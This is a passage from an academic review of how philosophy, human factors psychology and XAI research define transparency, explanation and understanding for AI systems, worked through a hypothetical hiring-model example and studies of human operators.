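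Walmsley regards older, rule-based AI programs as transparent in principle, but the patched climate models show that reading a program's code may not be enough to understand it in practice, even when people wrote every line.

### Seeing into a system and seeing through a tool

In all these senses, transparency means seeing *into* a system. Phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, use the word in almost the opposite sense. They call a tool transparent when a skilled user sees *through* it to the task, as a carpenter focuses on the nail and forgets the hammer. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, call the first kind *reflective transparency* and the second *transparency-in-use*. Some computer scientists also call a process transparent when users don't notice it. "We made the AI transparent to our recruiters" could therefore mean that the company had explained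 the AI to them or hidden it from them.

Michael Wheeler, whom Andrada and colleagues quote, observes that either kind of transparency can occur without the other. A mechanic may understand exactly how a device works but find it hard to ignore because it is broken. The reverse was true of EdgeRank, Facebook's algorithm for choosing posts. Users read their friends' news without noticing the algorithm, but could see very little of how it made its choices.

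The two kinds of transparency can also conflict, because one requires users to pay attention to the system and the other lets them work without thinking about it. After a year with the hiring system, the manager sees a score of 46 and thinks of a weak applicant, not of a model's output. Suppose the company now adds a panel to every application that shows the rule, the inputs and a log of the run, and asks the manager to read it before deciding. The manager can see more of how the system works, but now has to think about the system while screening. If the company instead replaced the scores with green and red ticks, screening would become smoother, but the manager would know less about the system.

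Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can be highly transparent in both ways at once, but it can be at different times. A driver on a busy road needs a navigation system that doesn't interrupt, but when planning the trip at home, the same driver may want to know why it recommends a certain route. In their view, seeing through a tool supports the basic ability to act, while seeing into it supports the ability to reflect on and change how one uses it. The manager needs to see through the tool to get through 200 applications, and to see into it to notice that the scores have been trusted too much.

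They also extend "seeing into" well beyond algorithms. It can include a system's material side, such as the energy that training consumes, and its effects on the user, such as a driver's declining ability to find the way unaided. (Human factors psychologists have a further use for "transparency", as a quality of an operator's display.)

### Disclosure and moral value

In business and politics, transparency often means that an organisation deliberately discloses information. Hayes and colleagues object that openness is an attitude, while transparency is a state of affairs, and that we can have either without the other. If the hiring company published its model's million weights, the applicant still couldn't tell why the score was 46. If an employee leaked the table of scores, the applicant could tell, even though the company had disclosed nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's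 AI Problem* points out that a public body's system can be technically transparent and still be legally and politically opaque, for example because the body procured it in secret.

Walmsley's "outward" transparency includes developers' openness about the purposes and values behind a system, about what it can and can't do, and about the fact that people are dealing with a machine. On the last of these, Walmsley gives the example of the airline Aer Lingus, which used a chatbot to answer customers on Twitter and told them so only if they asked. Developers need only be honest to disclose these things, but even honest developers may be unable to explain a system's inner workings, because they may not understand them.

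Hayes and colleagues propose that transparency is always *of* something, *for* an audience and *for* a purpose. It exists when information is available, the audience can access and understand it, and it is relevant and sufficient for the purpose. The table of scores meets every condition for an applicant deciding whether to retake the test. A regulator asking whether the system is fair to people who have cared for a relative would also need to know how many of them have employment gaps.

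The regulator's purpose makes this a case of what Hayes and colleagues call *moral transparency*, which gives people enough information to judge how a system supports or conflicts with relevant values. They value transparency mainly for what it makes possible, including fairness, accountability and autonomy. It can also conflict with privacy or a company's property rights. They therefore accept that a confidential auditor might see things the public can't, and that a company may use an opaque algorithm if it can show that the algorithm will do no harm.

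Walmsley gives two more reasons against full transparency. People can exploit what they know about a system, for instance by typing "Oxford" in invisible white text on a CV to fool a screening program. Machine learning is also useful partly because it finds patterns nobody knew about, so requiring people to understand every step could remove that benefit. Where transparency about the inner workings is impossible or unwise, Walmsley tentatively suggests *contestability*, giving people a way to challenge a decision, perhaps by appealing to a human reviewer.

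People can challenge a decision without knowing how a system reached it, though contestability replaces some kinds of transparency better than others. The applicant whose date the system misread doesn't need to know the algorithm or the code. But unless they learn that the company's record shows a gap, they are unlikely to think of sending proof of continuous employment.

### Why seeing may not be enough

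Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the ideal of transparency in *Seeing without knowing*. They argue that people who demand transparency tend to assume that seeing a system leads to knowing how it works, and that knowing how it works leads to controlling it. Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations, many of which are reasons why seeing may not lead to knowing, or knowing to control.

The first link fails when there is too much to see, as when an organisation hides an embarrassing record among hundreds of reams of paper. It also fails when people can see a system but still not understand it. Google's photo app once labelled Black people as gorillas, and according to Ananny and Crawford the engineers couldn't say precisely where the problem arose, despite complete access to the system. If a system keeps changing, even a full view shows it only at one moment. The second link fails when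 those who know have no power, or when those in power feel no shame. Transparency can also shift the work of oversight onto individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide what to do.

Ananny and Crawford prefer to look *across* a system rather than inside it, examining both the code and the people and institutions around it. In the hiring case, that would mean asking who set the threshold at 60, what the test measures, and whether managers ever overrule a score.

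Part of the disagreement is about how to define transparency. Hayes and colleagues cite Ananny and Crawford and respond by including understanding in the definition, so a system that people can see but not understand isn't transparent to them. Under this definition, the complaint about seeing without knowing applies to disclosure rather than transparency. The complaint about power holds under any definition, because an applicant can understand the scoring rule perfectly and still have no way to change it.

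Creel offers a partial reply, although it was aimed at philosophers of simulation. Humphreys thought that when opacity can't be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel agrees that some opacity will remain but argues that partial transparency is often enough for a particular task.

One of Creel's examples is LIME, which, applied to a medical system, might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as what led to a diagnosis of flu. A doctor could then notice if a listed symptom made no sense. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency, while admitting that the original system never builds the simple model from which LIME draws its list. That classification is generous, because the doctor has learned something about how the output varies near one case, which is closer to functional understanding than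 to knowledge of an algorithm.

The other example is stronger. Google researchers wanted to know which features an image-recognition network associated with dumbbells. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered it so that the network classified it more strongly as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also the arms lifting them, presumably because the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without an arm. The researchers still couldn't explain how the network worked as a whole, but they had learned enough to correct this fault, for instance by adding photographs of dumbbells on their own. Creel calls this run transparency because it revealed something about the training data, though we could equally say that it revealed part of the learned algorithm.

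The dumbbell case answers the technical half of Ananny and Crawford's criticism, since people can fix a fault without seeing everything. It doesn't answer the other half, because knowing about the arms was useful only to researchers who could retrain the network, and a rejected applicant who learns about the penalty can't retrain the system. Ananny and Crawford treat the limits of transparency as a starting point for better ways of holding systems accountable. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* takes up this suggestion and proposes accounts of public-sector systems that different groups of people would find relevant and useful.

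### Does transparency belong to the system?

A model has to be comprehensible to someone, though Afroogh and colleagues define transparency as a property of the model. Greif finds that authors who disagree about whether anyone can overcome opacity still tend to agree that opacity concerns the knowledge available to people. Andrada and colleagues likewise treat transparency as a relation between a user and a technology.

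Whether a system is transparent depends on its audience as well as its design. We can call a two-question decision tree transparent without naming an audience because almost any adult could follow it. Beisbart's definition explicitly specifies the audience as average scientists. When everyone has the same audience in mind, transparency looks like a property of the system alone. Problems arise when a developer is thinking of other developers and a regulator is thinking of applicants.

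The system still affects transparency, and for Greif complexity is only one of the reasons. Another is that the same basic operations can model almost anything. A single brushstroke in a painting may stand for a branch, but a computer's operations are more like letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing individually and can spell any word. Greif uses this point to draw Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Solving the first problem doesn't automatically solve the second.

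For example, a developer who had traced every operation in the hiring model still wouldn't know whether the penalty reflects early resignations, a former manager's prejudice or an accident of the training data. Greif thinks this problem is especially hard to solve in deep networks, because nobody chose their parts to represent anything. Mechanistic interpretability gives some reason for more optimism, but researchers identify what a network represents partly by checking which inputs produce each pattern of activity, so they too rely on knowing what the inputs mean to people.

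## What does transparency mean in human factors psychology?

Human factors is the study of people operating technical systems, from aircraft and power plants to software that recommends decisions. Its researchers usually start with a job, such as steering a ship or supervising drones, and ask what the operator needs to know to do it well. They value the three forms of transparency that Creel describes (knowledge of a system's algorithm, its code and its individual runs) only as far as that knowledge helps the operator.

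Mica Endsley, Betty Bolte and Debra Jones defined transparency in 2003 as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on people who work with AI, mostly in military settings, uses the same definition. Under this definition, a system is transparent only if its operator can understand and predict it. If the hiring company adds a full log of every run to the manager's screen and the manager still can't predict the scores, the system isn't transparent. A single sentence stating the rule might help the manager more than the log.

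This gives designers a sensible target, but it also means that a transparent system is by definition one the operator understands. To have something to test, experimenters vary what the screen shows and measure what operators know and do. When they call a display highly transparent, they mean it contains more information, which operators may or may not understand.

### Situation awareness

Much of this research relies on the concept of situation awareness, which Endsley defined in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A fighter pilot might notice three enemy aircraft flying close together, infer their goal from their position, and judge how likely they are to attack.

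Situation awareness concerns what is happening now, whereas a mental model concerns how a system works in general. A hiring manager with a perfect mental model of the scoring rule could still fail to notice that the system has misread a date on the current application. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. That number alone doesn't show how often researchers looked for the link and didn't find it, but the link is plausible because people rarely respond well to things they haven't noticed.

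### What a transparent screen shows

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned Endsley's idea into a guide for designing displays. They were writing for the US Army about "agents", systems such as robots that act with some independence. They define transparency as a quality of the interface, namely how well it helps an operator comprehend the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model sorts the information into three levels, which the hiring manager's screen could show like this:

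| Level | What the display shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | What the system is doing and what it proposes | Screening for interviews. Score: 46. Recommendation: reject. |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it proposes this, and which constraints it considered | The employment gap and the low test result together cost 16 points. Neither costs anything alone. |
| 3. Projections and uncertainty | What it expects to happen, and how sure that is | Likely to leave within a month if hired. Uncertain, because few past employees had both features. |

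The third row assumes that the model learned its penalty from employees who left early. If the job has changed since then, a manager could know exactly what the system predicts and still misjudge the applicant.

Displays can use icons instead of sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map for people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. A larger icon means the vehicle could reach a target sooner, and a more solid icon means it is better equipped for the mission. An operator who wonders why the agent didn't send the nearest vehicle can see from its faint icon that it lacks the right equipment.

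Endsley's levels build on each other, because people have to perceive something before they can comprehend it, but the levels of a display don't have to. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five early studies in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion. Most experiments add each kind of information to the previous ones, so operators never see the likely outcome without the reasoning.

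Bhaskara also describes a broader model by Joseph Lyons, in which a robot should convey its information about the *person* as well. The robot and the operator should agree on who is doing which task, and the robot should indicate when it detects that the operator is tired or distressed. In the hiring case, the system might suggest a break after the manager has rejected 50 applications in a row without opening one. Most XAI researchers would not consider this transparency, because the suggestion doesn't explain how the model works.

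Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust, because it can reveal that a system is unreliable. They want trust to be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Too much trust leads people to follow bad advice (misuse), and too little leads them to reject good advice (disuse).

### Information now and explanations later

The National Academies divide transparency into two parts. *Display transparency* gives operators a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of their situation awareness. *Explainability* provides the reasoning or factors behind something the system has already done or recommended. The Academies think that operators under time pressure will mostly rely on the display to make decisions, and that explanations will mostly improve operators' mental models, which should help them understand later situations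 faster. When there is enough time, both can affect a decision directly.

For the hiring manager, display transparency might be a panel beside each application. An explanation might come on Friday, when the manager reviews the week's rejections and learns that a gap matters only if the test result is also low. On Monday, the manager will read the panel faster and make fewer mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how much operators need to see in real time. Some argue that AI systems that keep learning will change faster than people can update their mental models, so operators will depend more on the display. Others think that operators in demanding situations are too busy to evaluate an AI system while it works, and should learn about it in training beforehand or in a debriefing afterwards. The answer probably depends on the job, since a manager can set an application aside for an hour but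 a ship's officer has to act in time to avoid a collision.

Timing also doesn't clearly separate transparency from explainability. A live panel that shows why an applicant scored 46 works in real time, but it also gives the reasoning behind a recommendation the system has already made. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes the two terms by content instead. Transparency discloses information, and explainability clarifies it. By this standard, displaying the scoring rule on the screen is transparency, while comparing two applicants who differ only in their test results, to help the manager see how the rule works, is explanation regardless of when it happens.

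### Experiments with operators

In a typical experiment, an automated system gives participants advice that is sometimes wrong, and the researchers vary how much the screen shows about the system. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to direct unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

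The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, for example about the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. The fullest display also added uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller displays and the improvements between displays, from which we can work out the rest:

| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
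|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

Somebody who always chose Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants did better than that with every display, so they weren't simply obeying the agent. The reasoning helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice, while the uncertainty information mainly helped them reject bad advice.

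Participants also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the agent was wrong equally often with both. They may have trusted it too much, or they may reasonably have felt safer with an agent whose mistakes they could catch, and a trust score alone can't show which.

Later work is less encouraging about people's ability to reject bad advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. An automated recommender was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the screen showed how much weight the recommender gave to factors such as fuel use. In the other half, it also showed graphs of how the recommender scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account.

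With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. They didn't reject any more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the recommender. Researchers describe such results with two measures from signal detection theory. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice:

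d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0. A higher d′ means people distinguish good advice from bad more accurately, and a lower c means they agree more readily. Suppose a new display raises the hit rate from 75% to 85%, but people still accept 40% of the wrong advice. Then d′ rises from 0.93 to 1.29, which looks like better judgement, and c falls from −0.21 to −0.39, but people still catch 60% of the system's mistakes, the same as before. The students' results followed this pattern, so a company that cared mainly about catching mistakes should not be reassured by the higher d′.

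The students may have caught so few extra mistakes partly because of how the recommender failed. It sometimes missed a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect, and the fuller display revealed these errors only to someone who compared the graphs with the map. The hiring manager would face the same problem with the misread date. A panel that cites an employment gap reveals the mistake only if the manager checks the applicant's career history, and a manager in a hurry may take the gap as a good reason to reject the applicant. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the uncertainty statements directly identified something participants might want to question.

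About half of the students also saw how confident the recommender was on every mission, as "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). This made no overall difference to their accuracy, which suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice. People can check a statement about fog, but a low confidence rating mostly gives them a reason to disagree.

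Students who are new to a task may behave differently from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 ship navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted its displays in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

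More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made it harder for them to understand the situation, but with more transparency, they understood the system's reasoning well even then. The design process may have helped. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developed the displays in workshops with five. Many XAI methods are developed without this kind of user research.

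The dissertation also includes a systematic review of 17 earlier studies. In these studies, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals, though results varied with the task and the type of system. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation. The experiment with students shows why this otherwise useful dependence is a concern when the system is wrong.

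### Workload and time

One reason not to add information to a screen is that the operator has to read it. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information, but thought a display could offset this by doing calculations for the operator. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

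In most studies, transparency has not increased workload. Three of the five studies in Bhaskara's review measured workload with this questionnaire, and none found that transparency affected it. The students in the 2024 experiment reported less work with the fuller display, perhaps because its graphs saved them some arithmetic. However, the National Academies cite one study in which information about uncertainty increased workload.

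Transparency can also make operators too slow, even if they feel no busier. Mercado and colleagues found no delay, and the students became faster. But the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is critical. If reading the panel of reasons added five seconds to each application, the hiring manager would need about 17 more minutes for 200 applications. A five-second delay could matter much more on a ship that has to turn immediately.

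### Why the results are hard to combine

Researchers can't vary transparency directly, so they operationalize it, which means choosing something observable to stand for it. They have chosen different things. The early studies in Bhaskara's review all began with a basic display and then added the agent's reasoning. What they added next varied, and so did the effects on trust:

| Experiment | Added after the reasoning | Effect on trust |
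|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty | Higher with all the information than with the plans alone |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Higher with predicted outcomes, but no clear benefit once uncertainty was there too |
| Wright and colleagues | The age of the agent's information | Slightly higher than with the reasoning alone |

An answer to whether "high transparency" increases trust would average the effects of showing uncertainty, predictions and the age of a report. Showing a report's age can also make decisions worse. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, participants guided a convoy, and an agent sometimes recommended a new route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it added that the report was an hour old, this benefit disappeared. The extra detail was true and relevant,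 but participants couldn't easily tell how to use it.

The tasks also differ. Participants in some studies chose between two plans, while Selkowitz and colleagues' participants watched a robot travel with a squad of soldiers. Even a single concept, such as situation awareness, can be measured in several ways. Selkowitz and colleagues measured it by pausing the simulation and asking factual questions about the robot's status, reasoning and expected outcomes. Theirs was the only one of Bhaskara's five studies to measure situation awareness, although the purpose of the three-level model was to improve it.

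Other researchers ask operators to rate their own awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used a questionnaire whose score rises with how well people think they understand a situation and falls with how demanding they find it. Participants scored lower when monitoring aerial vehicles than when monitoring ground vehicles, partly because they found the task more demanding. A person can find a task demanding and still know what is going on, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they would answer factual questions about the situation incorrectly.

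The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covers an even wider range of forms of transparency, including raw data, ratings of the system's confidence and instructions on how the algorithm works. Its average effect is good evidence that operators often benefit from more information about a system. But that average is little help to a designer who has room for one more line on the hiring manager's screen and must decide what it should say.

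### Transparency as something users perceive

Many surveys measure transparency by asking people how transparent a system seems. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each rated statements about an AI system they had used on a scale from 1 to 5. There were three statements on each topic, including how well the system explained itself and how visible its decision process was.

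People who gave higher ratings for explanations and visibility also said they understood the system better, with standardised coefficients of 0.35 for explanations and 0.30 for visibility. A coefficient of 0.35 means that people who rated explanations one standard deviation higher tended to rate their own understanding about a third of a standard deviation higher, with the other factors held constant. Trust was more closely associated with how accurate the system seemed (0.49) than with how well people thought they understood it (0.39).

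As Rehman acknowledges, these are associations between opinions. The survey didn't test respondents' understanding or record which kind of system they had in mind. It measured calibrated trust by asking respondents whether their trust matched the system's performance, and those who trusted their system more were more likely to say yes. They may have judged the system carefully, but people who trust a system far too much would presumably give the same answer.

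Perceived transparency is sometimes worth measuring. For example, applicants who find a hiring system opaque may complain or apply elsewhere, regardless of what it discloses. But a high rating doesn't show that a system is transparent by Endsley, Bolte and Jones's definition, because people who feel well informed may still predict its outputs wrongly.

### What builders and users of generative AI mean by it

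The experiments with operators mostly involve one person and one system with a narrow task. Generative AI is harder to fit into this picture because people use the same model for many purposes, and developers increasingly combine several models into a team. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who had built such multi-agent systems and also used them at work. They gave "transparency" a wide range of meanings:

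- Some meant a clear statement of what the system can and can't do, so that users don't rely on it too much.
- Some meant being able to see what each agent is doing and what information it has, mainly so that developers can find faults.
- Some meant a log that people can examine after something has gone wrong.
- Some meant open models and code that let others reproduce the results, or documents that describe a model's training data and known biases.

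Naik and colleagues group these meanings by whether they serve developers, users or governance. They also distinguish proactive transparency, which developers build in from the start, from reactive transparency, which people look for after a failure. One participant described a "catch-22" in which businesses need transparency to rely on these systems in the long run, but at first mostly want proof that the systems work. Developers may therefore postpone transparency until customers already depend on the product. The study had 13 participants from one organisation, so it can show how varied the meanings are but not how common each one is.

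Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed a larger group of 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. They conclude that the three groups understand transparency in similar ways. Their evidence is mostly about the goals of transparency, which participants chose from a list. Protecting privacy was among the top two goals for every group. The other was safety and reliability for users and policymakers, and fairness for builders. People can share a goal such as privacy and still disagree about what makes a system transparent, so this result is compatible with the variety that Naik and colleagues found.

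The groups differed more clearly in how well they thought current transparency practices met their needs. Only 28% of users said the practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Part of the reason may be that fewer users know where to look for information. For example, 76% of builders but only 32% of users had heard of model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limitations. A developer who publishes a model card can truthfully say that the information is available, even though most users don't know such cards exist.

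People also wanted to see different things for different tasks. Smith and colleagues asked participants to pick the three most useful features for an everyday question to a chatbot, and then for a question with more at stake. Among users, the share who chose a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% for the everyday question to 44% for a question about health. Sources, explanations and confidence ratings were popular in both cases.

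## Where do the definitions conflict, and what errors follow?

Two researchers can agree on every fact about the hiring system and still disagree about whether anyone has explained it, because they mean different things by "explanation". The same happens with "understanding" and "transparency". This table gives the most common use of each word in each discipline. For transparency, the relevant branch of psychology is human factors.

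| Word | Discipline | What has the property | What counts as success | Must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Philosophy | Usually a statement that answers a why-question | It shows what the outcome depended on | Yes, on most accounts |
| Explanation | Psychology | Whatever a person offers or accepts as an answer | People accept it or learn from it | No |
| Understanding | Philosophy | A person, in relation to a fact or a subject | The person grasps how things depend on each other | Disputed |
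| Understanding | Psychology | A person's mental model, as shown by a test or a rating | Correct answers about new cases, or a high self-rating | Yes for test answers, no for self-ratings |
| Transparency | Philosophy | A system, in relation to a person | The person knows what matters about it, or could easily find out | Yes, because knowledge must be true |
| Transparency | Human factors | A system or its display | The operator can understand and predict the system | Yes for predictions, no for ratings of how transparent it seems |

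People within each discipline also disagree. Philosophers dispute whether explanations are structures in the world or statements about it, and whether a false belief can be part of someone's understanding. Psychologists dispute whether explaining transfers knowledge or is something two people do together, and whether transparency belongs to a system or to its interface. Anyone who adopts "the philosophical definition" of one of these words is therefore taking a side in a dispute among philosophers.

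The differences in the last column of the table cause the most trouble. Suppose a recruiter tells the applicant that every employment gap lowers the score by 8 points, and the applicant is satisfied. A psychologist can count this as an explanation and study why it was convincing. Most philosophers would say it isn't one, because a gap alone doesn't lower the score. Both use the word consistently, but the company makes an error if it reports that applicants accepted its explanations and concludes that they now know why it rejected them.

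Even an accurate XAI output can leave people to work out the explanation themselves. Longo and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as evidence for the classification "young adult". The map doesn't show whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile. A developer might call the map an explanation because an XAI method produced it, but nobody has stated what the classification depended on.

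### Which of the three comes first?

Researchers also disagree about how the three words relate. Some treat transparency as a precondition of explanation. Verhagen's definitions suggest this order, because in them transparency means disclosing information and explainability means clarifying it.

Others consider explainability one part of transparency. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, distinguish prospective transparency, which tells people in advance how a system works in general, from retrospective transparency, which shows how and why it reached a particular decision. They count explainability as part of retrospective transparency. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, also treat transparency as the broader concept, which for them covers trade secrets, the origins of the data, and whether ordinary users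 know enough about algorithms to follow what they see.

Explanation and transparency can also be defined in terms of understanding. Endsley, Bolte and Jones define transparency as understandability and predictability, and Hoffman and colleagues count something as an explanation only if it suits the user's needs and existing knowledge.

The choice matters when somebody says, "We made the hiring system more transparent by giving managers SHAP charts."

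| Ordering | What follows for the claim |
|---|---|
| Transparency is a precondition of explanation | It is backwards, because the charts describe a model that is as hidden as before |
| Explainability is a part of transparency | It is true as soon as the charts appear, even if nobody reads them |
| Understanding defines the other two | It is unproven until somebody tests what the managers learned |

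None of these orderings works in every case. A recruiter can run the model on an altered application and truthfully tell the applicant that the score would have been 62 without the gap. On Woodward's account this explains something even though nobody has looked inside the model, so not every explanation requires transparency about the inner workings. If explainability is part of transparency, a chart that misleads every manager could still make the system more transparent.

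Defining explanation in terms of understanding can be circular. Strevens holds that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it. A researcher who accepts this can't also define an explanation as whatever produces understanding. Researchers can avoid the circle by asking people what the system would do in various cases, which doesn't require first deciding what an explanation is. I wouldn't expect research on people to benefit from defining these terms in an order that never requires asking people anything.

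In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but their own definitions of transparency conflict. In their text, transparency covers every method by which an AI system conveys the meaning of its results, including vague ones. In their table of definitions, it means that people without a technical background can access and understand the system's internal mechanisms. A LIME chart for a neural network would meet the definition in the text but not the one in the table.

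Larsson and Heintz suggest that "transparency" is hard to define because people commonly talk about knowing as if it were seeing. They therefore associate "transparency" with knowledge and "black box" with ignorance before anyone has checked what a person knows.

### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have named two measurement errors that loose definitions cause. The *jingle fallacy*, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The *jangle fallacy*, which Truman Kelley named in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

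The lending experiment by Chromik and colleagues shows how the jingle fallacy could arise. The online participants rated their understanding above the middle of the scale but predicted the model's outputs only a little better than chance. Both results are about "understanding", but a review that combined ratings from some studies with test scores from others would average two different things. "Transparency" causes the same problem. Larsson and Heintz mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven things to address, including data, goals and compliance, but only one of the seven is specifically about algorithms.

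Measures of satisfaction can lead to the jangle fallacy, in which two names for the same thing are taken to mean two different things. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand a system. Other researchers ask people to rate their "perceived understanding", which is nearly the same thing. Researchers who gave people both questionnaires might find that satisfaction strongly predicts perceived understanding, and present this as a discovery about how explanations work. Rehman's survey of AI users could have a milder version of this problem, because ratings of a system's visibility and of one's own understanding may both reflect a general impression of being well informed.

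A standard formula helps to show how strongly two questionnaires would correlate if they measured the same thing:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistent a questionnaire's results are. Suppose a questionnaire on satisfaction and another on perceived understanding each have a reliability of 0.8. If they measure exactly the same thing, their true correlation is 1, and their measured correlation should be about 0.8. A measured correlation close to 0.8 would therefore suggest that satisfaction and perceived understanding are the same thing. If a self-rating of understanding and a prediction test were equally reliable but had a measured correlation of only 0.2, their true correlation would be 0.25. It would then be misleading to call both of them "understanding" without saying which is meant.

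### When the three come apart

Some experiments separate explanation, understanding and transparency. One draws on a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if they heard a real one, such as being in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the person needed to go first.

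In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether software could have a similar effect. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebic, or empty, ones. The group that saw placebic explanations trusted the prototype about as much as the group that saw real ones. In the hiring case, a placebic explanation might be "You scored 46 because our system calculated your score from your application."

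The study had too few people in each group to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. The photocopier experiment is also a reason to doubt that placebic explanations would satisfy a rejected applicant. When the request was to copy 20 pages, 24% of people agreed whether they were given an empty reason or none at all, while 42% agreed when given a real reason. People may examine a reason more carefully when more is at stake.

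Language models have made the problem more pressing because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reported an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike placebic explanations, the explanations in this experiment contained information, and the contradictions helped because readers could notice them.

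Transparency can also fail to help people who do understand a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with a total of 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models gave the same predictions, but some participants could see the features and their weights, while others saw only a black box. The number of features also varied.

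Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, so by that test they understood it better. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

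A hiring manager could have the same trouble. Suppose a typing error gives an applicant an employment gap of 90 years. A manager who is busy checking the score against the rule on the screen may understand how the model works, and correctly conclude that a gap and a low test result give a score of 46, but misunderstand the applicant's case by never noticing that a 90-year gap must be an error.

People's performance can also differ from their own assessment of it, as Fernandes and colleagues found when people solved logic problems with AI. So better performance, a better grasp of the model and more accurate self-assessment are separate results, and showing one doesn't establish the others.

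### What European law requires

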